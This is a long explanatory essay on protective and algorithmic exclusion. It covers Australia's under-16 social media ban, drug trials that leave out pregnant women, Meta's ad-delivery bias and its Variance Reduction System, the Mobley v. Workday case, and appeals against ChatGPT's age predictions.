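Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked another 300,000 by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year. But Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so these totals include many children several times.

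Surveys of children show a much smaller change. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, follows 803 children aged 10 to 15 who were surveyed around the time the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent, because several of the platforms work without logging in and children can borrow someone else's account. Of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the law and none afterwards, but 10 of those 13 were still using a restricted platform.

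Most of the children who kept accounts had little need to evade age checks. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said an age check had got their age wrong. About 37 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or over, but only 7 percent had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Smalley (2026) reports in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* that eSafety is investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat are complying.

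Another study came closer to isolating the law's effect. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 teenagers before the law and three months after it. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cut-off with people just above it. A boy of 15 years and 11 months is much like one of 16 years and one month, except that the law covers only the first. The summer holidays or a publicity campaign would affect both boys, but could look like an effect of the law in a simple before-and-after comparison. Few of the 408 can have been that close to 16, however, so the study could easily miss a modest effect. Older teenagers may also change their habits when younger friends lose their accounts, which would distort the comparison.

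Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a study in which more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 percent had used a fake account, and between 9 and 29 percent had used someone else's. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

The newest survey found much the same in July. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had lost an account, while 105 had kept or created at least one, so at least 26 had lost one account and had another. Daily use across the whole sample was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. With so few teenagers and more than two years between the surveys, only a large change would have been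 detectable.

### What happened to the children

Some online activity moved elsewhere. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent. Children also played online games more often, but did not use AI chatbots more often. More of them used Pinterest, which the law did not cover at the time. A group chat with school friends may well be better for a 13-year-old than an endless feed of videos, but the survey did not test this.

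Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents did not know also rose, from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Some parents may have assumed that the law had worked, and some children may have started hiding their accounts. A girl who hides her account may be slower to tell her parents if a stranger threatens her there. News coverage may also have made parents unusually watchful just before the law took effect, so part of the rise may be a return to normal.

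The children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing stayed the same. About 65 percent said the law had not affected them, 20 percent said it had affected them negatively, and 11.5 percent said positively. This result is almost no evidence about whether leaving social media helps, because so few children left. If four in 100 children stopped and each one's wellbeing improved by half a standard deviation, a large effect, average wellbeing would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. The significant changes that eSafety found elsewhere in the survey ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, so it would almost certainly have missed an improvement or decline of 0.02.

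Families gave a more positive account to Ipsos, which surveyed about 2,000 parents and children before and after the ban. According to the Family Online Safety Institute's *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026), most parents and most children reported benefits for children's mental health, although half of the children had kept at least some of their accounts. Both surveys asked people what they thought the law had done, and parents who wanted it may be inclined to see improvement, so changes in measured sleep or distress would be more convincing.

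There are also signs that the ban has drawbacks. Perryman (2026) reports research in which it had significantly affected 26 percent of young people. Of those, 51 percent were seeing less news, or about 13 percent of the whole group.

AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use* (2026) describes an Adelaide University study that linked moderate use to better wellbeing than either heavy use or none. EducationHQ's *A balanced approach to social media might not be so bad* explains that the data covered more than 100,000 pupils between 2019 and 2022, before the ban, so the study does not show the ban's effects. Teenagers who used no social media in those years may already have been lonelier than their classmates, and taking it away from everyone could have quite different results.

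Whether a teenager benefits from exclusion probably depends on whether her friends leave too. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that teenagers wanted two in three of their peers to comply with the ban before they did, and that they saw those who complied as less popular. Compliance fell to about 5 percent two months later. A 15-year-old who loses Snapchat while her friends keep it misses their plans and jokes, but if they all leave together, they can make plans somewhere else. A ban could therefore hurt the first few teenagers it excludes and still help them once most of their friends have left. eSafety found a small shift in that direction, with the share of children who thought that people their age without social media were missing out falling from 43.3 to 36.3 percent.

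### Pregnant women and drug trials

Medicine has a much longer record of protective exclusion. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. In 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration advised drug companies to keep most women who could become pregnant out of early trials. It dropped that policy in 1993, but researchers commonly continued to exclude pregnant women. Yet the thalidomide disaster happened because companies sold the drug widely without first establishing whether it could harm a foetus, not because researchers had tested it in a careful trial in pregnant women.

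Some pregnant women have epilepsy, asthma or depression, and leaving these untreated can endanger both mother and child. If a drug's trials included no pregnant women, doctors have to guess whether it is safe for them and how much to give. The usual dose may be wrong because pregnancy changes how the body processes many drugs. For example, the body clears the epilepsy drug lamotrigine faster during pregnancy, so a woman who stays on her usual dose may start having seizures again.

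Excluding pregnant women from drug trials moves risk from a few closely observed volunteers to a much larger number of patients. Suppose a drug damages 10 percent of the foetuses exposed to it. If researchers gave it to 200 pregnant women, it would injure about 20 children. That would stand out against the six or so birth defects expected in any 200 births, and the researchers might stop before all 200 women had taken it. If the drug went on sale untested in pregnancy and 10,000 pregnant women took it before doctors noticed a pattern, it would injure about 1,000 children. Exclusion can also do harm when a drug is safe, if women go without it because nobody can tell them it is safe.

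The first large trials of COVID-19 vaccines also excluded pregnant women, although the disease was more dangerous to them than to other women of the same age. When vaccination began in December 2020, doctors had almost no trial evidence to offer them, and British officials at first advised against routine vaccination in pregnancy. Later studies of vaccinated women found no increase in miscarriages.

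Researchers can still test a new drug on animals and other adults before inviting pregnant women who need the treatment anyway. An AI company that bans teenagers faces a similar loss of knowledge, because it stops learning how its chatbot affects them. Meanwhile, those who lie about their age keep using it and are treated as adults.

### Women and night work in Bangladesh

Johnson Controls barred women from jobs to protect their future children, but employers also turn women away for the women's own safety. Employers seldom say so, which makes the practice hard to measure. Buchmann, Meyer and Sullivan (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, measured it with two field experiments in Bangladesh, both involving a night-shift job that provided transport at the end of the shift.

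In the first experiment, some employers learned about the transport and others did not. Buchmann and colleagues found that demand for female workers was 21 percent lower among those who did not. Knowing about the transport made the job seem safer for women, but it gave employers no new reason to think that women would work better and did not change whether they liked employing women. This difference in demand therefore reflects the employers' wish to protect women.

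Buchmann and colleagues also tested a cash payment that would let women buy safe transport. Employers responded less to the cash than to the transport. The researchers interpret this as a sign that employers were preventing women from making their own choices. Another explanation is that employers doubted whether women could find safe transport at that hour, or feared blame if someone attacked a worker on her way home.

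The second experiment varied whether applicants knew about the transport. When women did not know about it, 15 percent fewer of them applied, so they evidently cared about the danger too. But most of the women who would have applied knowing about the transport still applied without knowing. An employer who rejects them for their own safety is overruling women who were willing to take the job.

Buchmann and colleagues combined both experiments in a model of the labour market. In its simulations, ending paternalistic discrimination narrowed the gap between men's and women's employment by 24 percent and raised women's wages by 21 percent. These figures are less certain than the experimental ones because they depend on the model's assumptions, and a night job in Bangladesh may not resemble jobs elsewhere. The experiments did not measure whether the women employers passed over were any safer,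 but they are strong evidence that protection can keep women out of jobs, and that an employer can often do better by making the job safer and telling people about it than by excluding women.

### Which exclusions have evidence behind them

The evidence of benefit is strongest for narrow restrictions. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT reliably refused to engage in sexual role play or provide methods of self-harm. Nobody has measured how many injuries this prevents, but a teenager who cannot get self-harm instructions from a chatbot has lost nothing of value, so even a small benefit would justify the refusal. The evidence for alerts and crisis referrals is weaker, because they often failed when needed during testing.

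There is good evidence that exclusion harmed people when it took away something they needed, such as a job or a treatment that doctors understood. In both cases, the people who made the rule did not suffer the harm. A researcher who leaves pregnant women out of a drug trial avoids the risk of injuring a child in it, but pregnant women who later take the drug have to guess at their dose.

It is not yet clear whether bans that cover a whole service leave the people they exclude better off. Australia's law has not kept enough children off social media to show what happens when they leave. eSafety scheduled another survey for November and December 2026 and plans to compare children who still have accounts with those who do not. That comparison will need care because the children who kept their accounts may be the ones who wanted them most.

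OpenAI moved teenage accounts into ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so it could have chosen at random which ones went first. With the families' consent, researchers could then have compared sleep, distress and self-harm between the teenagers who had been moved and those still waiting. The same method would work for the next safeguard the company introduces.

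## What happens when deliberate exclusion is forbidden

The obvious response to harmful exclusion is to forbid it. Facebook's advertising system is a good test of whether a ban gives the excluded people equal access. American law prohibits discrimination in housing advertisements, Facebook has removed the tools that made such discrimination easy, and any researcher can buy ads and study who receives them.

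### Excluding people by "ethnic affinity"

In October 2016, Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. of the news organisation ProPublica bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters. Using Facebook's own menu, they excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity", and Facebook approved the ad within minutes. Facebook inferred these affinities from the pages and posts users liked, so the label was a proxy for race, which it had never asked users to state. A year later, after Facebook had promised to stop discriminatory housing ads, it approved dozens more from ProPublica that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers.

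In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others. It agreed to stop letting advertisers choose audiences for housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes Changes to Housing, Employment, and Credit Ads* lists "multicultural affinity", the later name for ethnic affinity, among the options Facebook removed.

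Under the current rules in *Special Ad Categories*, a guide from Facebook's owner, Meta, advertisers must declare that an ad is for housing, a job or a financial product. In the United States, they must include all genders and all adult ages in the audience for these ads, and any area they choose must have a radius of at least 15 miles. They may not exclude a location within that circle, so a landlord who wants to avoid a Black neighbourhood cannot cut it out of the circle. The rules therefore cover some of the most obvious proxies for protected characteristics as well as the characteristics themselves.

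### Neutral audiences, skewed delivery

An advertiser chooses the audience for an ad, and Facebook then chooses which people in that audience see it. This second step, called ad delivery, depends partly on Facebook's predictions of who will respond.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought job ads targeted at the same audience and compared who Facebook showed them to. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an 85 percent female audience, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached a 75 percent Black audience. The researchers also tried pictures that were too transparent for people to see but that software could still detect. Delivery was still skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was choosing recipients by the picture's content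 before users had reacted to it.

*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes three main causes of skewed delivery. A platform's predictions of relevance may reflect stereotypes, and groups may differ in how often they actually click on an ad. The third cause is competition from other advertisers. Lambrecht and Tucker found that an ad for careers in science and technology, meant to be gender-neutral, reached more men than women because other advertisers had bid up the price of reaching women. A platform trying to get the most from a small budget will show the ad to the cheaper audience.

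In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested a version of the defence that the skew arises because more men are qualified for lumber jobs or want them. They used pairs of jobs that required the same qualifications. Facebook showed an ad for delivery drivers at Domino's to a larger share of men than an ad for drivers at Instacart, a grocery delivery company whose drivers are more often women. Qualifications cannot explain that difference. A user who missed the ad also had no way to tell Facebook that its guess about her was wrong.

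One part of the 2019 settlement failed more directly. Facebook's Lookalike Audience tool found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audience, which was not supposed to use characteristics such as age and gender. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found persistent demographic bias in both tools. If a company's customers are mostly young men, the software can use other data about them to find more young men, even without knowing anyone's age or gender.

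### How the Variance Reduction System works

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over its housing ads and settled the case on the same day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three allegations: that Meta let advertisers target housing ads by protected characteristics, that its Lookalike and Special Ad Audience tools considered those characteristics, and that its ad delivery software did too. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters (2022), but agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. It also agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system to reduce skew in ad delivery.

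Meta called this the Variance Reduction System. It compares two figures for each group. The eligible ratio describes the audience that could have received the ad, and the delivery ratio describes the one that did. Both count impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad to one user:

Eligible ratio = impressions of all ads that the group's eligible members received in the past 30 days / impressions of all ads that all eligible users received in the past 30 days

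Delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group / all impressions of this ad

The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

Variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose a housing ad has eligible ratios of 20 percent for Black users, 20 percent for Hispanic users, 50 percent for white users and 10 percent for everyone else. Facebook delivers 12 percent of the impressions to Black users, 16 percent to Hispanic users, 62 percent to white users and 10 percent to everyone else. The gaps are 8, 4, 12 and 0 points, so the variance is half of 24, or 12 percent. To match the eligible ratios, Facebook would have to move 12 of every 100 impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression narrows the gaps of two groups, the one that loses it and the one that gains it.

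The system changes delivery by changing bids. Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person and ranks them by total value:

Total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose an advertiser bids 10 to show a housing ad, the ad's quality score is 0.05, and Facebook estimates a 2 percent chance that a certain woman will respond and a 1 percent chance that a certain man will. The ad is worth 0.25 in her auction and 0.15 in his. If the best rival ad is worth 0.20 in both, only the woman sees the housing ad. If the Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid for the man by 1.6, the ad's value in his auction rises to 0.21 and he sees it too.

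The system receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, but not the user's sex. It predicts whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce the variance. Meta needs data on sex and race to measure the variance, so it uses the gender that users give and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The system therefore depends on estimates of race, even though it is meant to stop Facebook from treating people differently by race. The settlement allows Meta to use these estimates only for aggregate measurements.

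### What counted as compliance

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads with low variance. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance | Share of ads required by April 2023 | Share of ads required by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% |
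| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% |

Even at the end of 2023, Meta had to keep racial variance at 10 percent or less for only 81 percent of ads. Imana and colleagues point out that the targets count every ad equally, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million. They examined almost 33,000 political ads, which they assume are similar in size to housing ads, and found that the largest 19 percent had received 79 percent of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers did not find that it had done so.

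Another weakness is that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If men and women have equal eligible ratios, an ad that Facebook shows once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The eligible ratio is also based on impressions, so if women are half of an audience but use Facebook more and see 60 percent of the ads shown to that audience, the system will aim to give them 60 percent of the housing ad's impressions.

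The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance every four months as an outside reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the government's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied. It ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so it could have caught an arithmetic error much more easily than a false count of impressions.

### Did the skew fall?

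Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of the system. Meta applies it to any ad that the buyer declares to be for housing, so the researchers bought each ad twice and declared only one copy as housing. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

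The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They tested six ads on three audiences each, once for race and once for gender, which made 36 pairs of ad copies. The two copies in each pair went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other.

In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of them it fell below 5 percent. For gender, the variance was below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests even without the system, so there was less room for improvement.

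The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads Meta had applied the system to. This makes the result partly circular, because ads are usually close to their own average. But the golf ad and the hair-product ad would normally attract very different audiences, so they could not both be close to the average unless the system had pulled them together. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the system makes delivery more uniform, but it cannot show that Meta chose the right ratio to aim for.

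The results were much worse for job and credit ads, which Meta had voluntarily added to the system. Without the system, between 60 and 65 percent of the hair-product ad's impressions went to Black users. When the researchers declared it a housing ad, the share fell to 43 or 44 percent, close to their estimated eligible ratio of 42 percent. When they declared it a job or credit ad, the share was between 55 and 60 percent, and the variance stayed above 10 percent. The researchers tested only one ad this way, but the contrast suggests that the court's targets affected what Meta did.

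### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 percent. These figures largely reflect the same change. If $20 reaches 9.82 percent fewer people, the cost per person rises by about 11 percent, and averaging the changes in 36 separate tests can easily account for the rest. The increase also fits how the system works, because it raises bids for people the ad would otherwise have lost to a rival, and those people tend to cost more to reach. Meta could have absorbed this cost, but passed it on to advertisers without showing them how the system had changed their bids.

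The lower reach can lead to levelling down, in which the gap between groups narrows without the worse-off group gaining. Imana and colleagues looked for this in six tests of the hair-product ad, three by race and three by gender. In four of the six, the system reduced reach in both groups. In a fifth, one group's reach fell a lot and the other's did not rise by a similar amount.

All three gender tests showed levelling down, but only one of the race tests did. Simple arithmetic offers a likely reason. Let a be the underserved group's share of the people reached without the system, b its share with the system, and c the overall fall in reach. The group gains only if:

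b(1 − c) > a

When an ad's total reach falls by 9.82 percent, a group's share of the audience must be about 11 percent larger than before to make up for the loss. Suppose an ad reaches 1,000 people, 420 of them men, and the system raises men's share from 42 to 45 percent. The ad now reaches 902 people, of whom 406 are men, so 14 fewer men see it. A larger correction can overcome the loss. If white users' share rises from 38 to 57 percent, the ad reaches 514 white users instead of 380. The system is therefore most likely to hurt everyone when the original skew was small.

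Six tests of one ad cannot show how often this happens to housing ads. Even when fewer people see an ad, the same number may get homes. If a landlord has one flat to let, one person will get it whether 900 people see the ad or 1,000, and with fewer viewers each has less competition. A more even audience may then be worth having even if fewer people in both groups see the ad. The loss is more serious for a college that has room for more students or a benefit that everyone eligible can claim, because each person who misses the ad may lose a place or payment that nobody else gets instead.

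### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person, so Meta's system was more expensive than it had to be.

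However, the comparison was with the Variance Reduction System, not an ordinary campaign. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences, since some groups cost more to reach. Few advertisers could copy the method. The researchers knew people's race from voter records, but most landlords don't know the race of the people they advertise to, and Meta's rules forbid them to select an audience by gender. Meta could split the budget for them, using the estimates of race that its current system uses.

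That would mean deciding who sees each housing ad by race and sex, which is what the original ban was meant to prevent. A good motive is a weak defence in American discrimination law, as *Johnson Controls* showed, so a company that adopted this method without a court's approval would be taking a legal risk even if its purpose was to include every group. Meta's existing system reduces the risk by keeping individual users' race and gender out of its bidding decisions, though that may be one reason it performs worse.

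### People without a label

Splitting a budget by group leaves out anyone whose group the platform does not know. Corpus and Koenecke found this problem on Google, which labels each user's gender as male, female or unknown. Many people who search without logging in are labeled unknown. Earlier research suggests that unknown users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so ads aimed only at men and women could miss people a public service particularly wants to reach. Similarly, Meta's system excludes impressions shown to users of unknown gender when it calculates gender variance, so Facebook could show these users very few housing ads without affecting its score.

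Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google ads to promote a website for people starting businesses. The agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. It told Google to maximize clicks in one campaign and the number of people who used the website's resources in the other.

Google does not let advertisers aim at unknown users alone, but it does let them combine unknown users with one gender. The researchers therefore alternated between two arrangements over six weeks. In the first, one ad went to women and another to men and unknown users. In the second, one went to men and another to women and unknown users. They then compared how many of the impressions with a known gender had gone to men:

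| Campaign | Original, all users | Ads aimed at one gender | Ads aimed at one gender plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Most use of the website | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

In the campaign for clicks, targeting one gender corrected slightly more than half of the skew. Adding unknown users left nearly all of it in place, and the change from 55.0 to 54.7 percent is well within the margin of error. In the other campaign, the original skew slightly favoured women. Adding unknown users brought the split closest to equal, while targeting one gender overcorrected.

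Prices explain part of this. In the campaign for clicks, the agency's spending on the single-gender ads was split almost equally between men and women, but men received 52.2 percent of the impressions, which implies that each impression shown to a woman cost about 10 percent more. To show the ad equally often to men and women, the agency would have had to spend about 52 percent of the money on women and adjust that share as prices changed.

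The single-gender ads cost the most per impression, the original campaigns cost the least, and the ads that included unknown users fell in between. An agency can therefore choose between correcting the imbalance it can measure and reaching people it cannot classify. For a website meant for everyone, including unknown users seems the better choice when the imbalance is only a few points, since excluding them would remove a small disadvantage for women by completely shutting out people Google knows little about.

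### After the court's oversight

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The bans on targeting remain in place. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* still forbids advertisers to "wrongfully exclude specific groups of people from seeing their ads" and requires them to declare ads for housing, jobs and financial products. In July, Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) added a small requirement. Advertisers who narrow the audience for such an ad must now state whether they want Meta's automated audience tool, instead of leaving the setting blank.

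It is much harder to tell what happened to the Variance Reduction System. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log for developers that runs to November 5, does not mention it. Meta could have kept the system, relaxed its targets or switched it off without changing anything that advertisers see. Anyone can check a ban on choosing an audience by gender by opening the menu, but to check delivery, researchers would have to buy paired ads again, as Imana and colleagues did while the settlement was in force.

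Meta has reasons to keep the system, since private groups can still sue under the Fair Housing Act and removing a safeguard it had agreed to build would look bad in court. But the system also makes ads more expensive, and Meta did not reduce variance as far for job and credit ads, where it used the system voluntarily, as it did for housing ads. Without a court to set targets and a reviewer to report on them, variance in housing ads could rise towards the level in job ads.

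### Mobley v. Workday

Someone who is never shown an ad may not know she missed an opportunity, but Derek Mobley knew which jobs he had missed. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

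The EEOC said it had found written age cut-offs in iTutorGroup's software, but Mobley has no equivalent evidence against Workday. He alleges that Workday's tools learn from data about employers' existing staff and past choices, and so favour applicants who resemble those staff. Such a tool could disadvantage older applicants because of their long careers or gaps in employment, even if it never received their dates of birth.

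Workday denies that its software discriminates. It says its customers, not Workday, make the hiring decisions and control how they use the tools. It also says the software compares the skills in an application with those the employer asks for, and that Workday has not trained its AI to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. This last point is a direct answer to an accusation of deliberate exclusion, but a much weaker answer to Mobley's main claim, because software can produce unequal results without identifying anyone's age, as happened with both Facebook's delivery system and its Special Ad Audience tool.

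In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. Without that theory, Mobley might have had to sue more than 100 employers separately, each with only a small part of the evidence. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue.

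In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim if Workday's tools had screened them since September 2020. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, since its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that time. Lin replied that widespread discrimination would not be a reason to refuse to notify the people affected. In July 2025, she extended the group to applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday had bought. These rulings determined who could sue whom but did not decide whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

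To win, the applicants will need to link a worse result for older people to a particular feature of the software. Suppose a tool puts forward 30 percent of applicants under 40 and 20 percent of those over 40. That gap might come from the tool, or from differences in the qualifications each employer asked for. The applicants would have to compare people with similar qualifications, using records that Workday and its customers hold. Even then, employers have an easier defence under age law than under Title VII, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age and do not have to prove business necessity.

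Age claims by applicants are also legally uncertain. Federal appeals courts based in Atlanta and Chicago have held that the age statute's disparate-impact rule protects employees but not job applicants. Those decisions do not bind a court in California, but the disagreement gives Workday an argument it could eventually take to the Supreme Court.

### The retreat from disparate impact

These cases depend heavily on disparate-impact law because a learned model rarely contains an explicit rule such as "reject women over 55". Without one, disparate treatment is hard to prove, but a disparate-impact claim can start from the results. The government's complaint against Meta used both theories. It alleged disparate treatment because Meta had classified users by protected characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on them, and disparate impact because of those algorithms' effects on different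 groups. If Meta had removed every protected characteristic from its software and delivery had stayed skewed, only the disparate-impact theory would clearly have applied.

The federal government has since abandoned most of its work on that theory. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to begin removing rules that supported it. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. A year earlier, the agency had argued in a brief in Mobley's case that the law could cover a company like Workday.

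Other agencies moved to remove disparate impact from their rules. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from its fair-lending rules. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, whose investigation had led to the case against Meta, proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving the question to the courts. The same policy continued in June 2026, when the Justice Department issued its opinion against the EEOC's guidelines and the EEOC withdrew old guidance later that month.

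Defenders of this retreat argue that liability for unequal results pushes companies to sort people by race to avoid lawsuits. Meta's system partly supports that argument, since Meta began estimating users' race to reduce its variance. But without correction, the delivery system skewed audiences by more than 10 percent in all 18 of the racial tests by Imana and colleagues. A rule against considering race would have left that skew in place and made it harder to measure.

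The agencies cannot repeal the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. Private claimants can therefore still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The government could still bring a disparate-treatment case against a platform that fed race directly into its housing algorithm. But a renter whose only evidence is that people like her rarely see an ad must first learn that the ad exists, and must now find a lawyer willing to pay for the testing.

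## What can be done for the people left out

A lawsuit can take years and helps only people who know that a system excluded them. Companies and governments can offer quicker remedies, but the right one depends on why someone was left out. An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a child needs that error corrected. A good applicant who came 101st for 100 places needs another chance somewhere else, because admitting her after a second review would only push out the person who came 100th.

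### The right to be an exception

Most appeals require the excluded person to show that the system was wrong about her. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that the decision-maker should carry more of this burden. Before applying a rule learned from data, it should take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception, and more care when the decision could do more harm. Under this standard, a lender could not justify rejecting an applicant just by saying that its model is right 95 percent of the time, because the applicant may be among the other 5 percent.

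People can become exceptions because the training data includes few people like them or because the model is too simple to capture their circumstances. Others become exceptions because the model is used somewhere new, as when one trained on American court records is used in Britain. Sometimes the inputs leave out a fact that matters. For example, a computer science department that admits graduate students by their undergraduate subject and grades will overlook a good applicant who studied something else and learned to program at work. The department cannot list such people in advance, because it would already have changed the rule if it knew who they were.

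Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to weigh individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Individualisation is how much the rule takes into account about the particular person. A lending model that uses an applicant's age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only her age and address. But extra detail can leave less evidence to base a decision on. A hospital may have had hundreds of past patients of the same age, height and weight as a new one, but none whose weight also matched the new patient's in every earlier year of life.

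More information reduces some kinds of uncertainty but not others. A forecaster who knows today's temperature can predict tomorrow's better, but nobody can know how a student will do at university before she has met her friends or found a tutor. The more harm a decision can do, the less of this uncertainty is acceptable. In Cen and Raghavan's most extreme example, a government predicts at birth who will commit murder and locks those babies up for life. Even if a model used every fact available at birth, its predictions would be too uncertain to justify that.

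The right does not depend on proving a mistake, so it is useful where mistakes are impossible to prove. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can never show that she would have come to court. A judge who jailed her on a coin toss would have wronged her even if she had been planning to flee. To enforce the right, Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure modelled on disparate-impact claims. The excluded person first shows that the decision-maker neglected one of the three factors. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would cost too much or harm others disproportionately. The excluded person can still win by proposing a better procedure without those drawbacks.

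Cen and Raghavan's proposal would have helped Eric Loomis, whose case led to the written warnings on COMPAS reports, because the state would have had to justify relying on his risk score in his case. The Wisconsin court reasoned that he could have denied or explained the information behind the score, although the method for calculating it was a trade secret.

The proposal is harder to apply to protective exclusion. Cen and Raghavan tell an uncertain decision-maker to choose the less harmful outcome, which is easy to identify when one outcome is prison. A chatbot company that is unsure of a user's age may harm an adult by restricting her or harm a child by not restricting him, and Cen and Raghavan leave measuring harm to others. Under their framework, a mild restriction that an adult can quickly lift still needs little individual scrutiny, while a betting company that closed people's accounts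 on equally weak evidence would need much more.

### Appealing against ChatGPT's guess

ChatGPT lets adults appeal its age predictions, which is a form of individual assessment on a large scale. When an updated prediction moves an adult into ChatGPT for Teens, her account stays open and she receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. According to OpenAI, the outside company Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. The ID must be valid and show her name, photograph and date of birth, but she can cover its number. Once she has proved her age, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

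Checking a user's ID does well by Cen and Raghavan's standards because it replaces a guess about her age, based partly on when she uses ChatGPT, with direct evidence that leaves almost no uncertainty. A selfie only replaces one estimate with another, so a 19-year-old who looks young and has no valid ID may have no way to prove she is an adult.

Access to the appeal is also less certain than OpenAI intended. In January, the company promised that wrongly restricted adults would always have a "fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but its current help page says that not every account can use verification. Adults reclassified by an updated age prediction can verify at any time. Others have to check whether their account is eligible, and a bug in the phone apps shows the option to some people who cannot use it.

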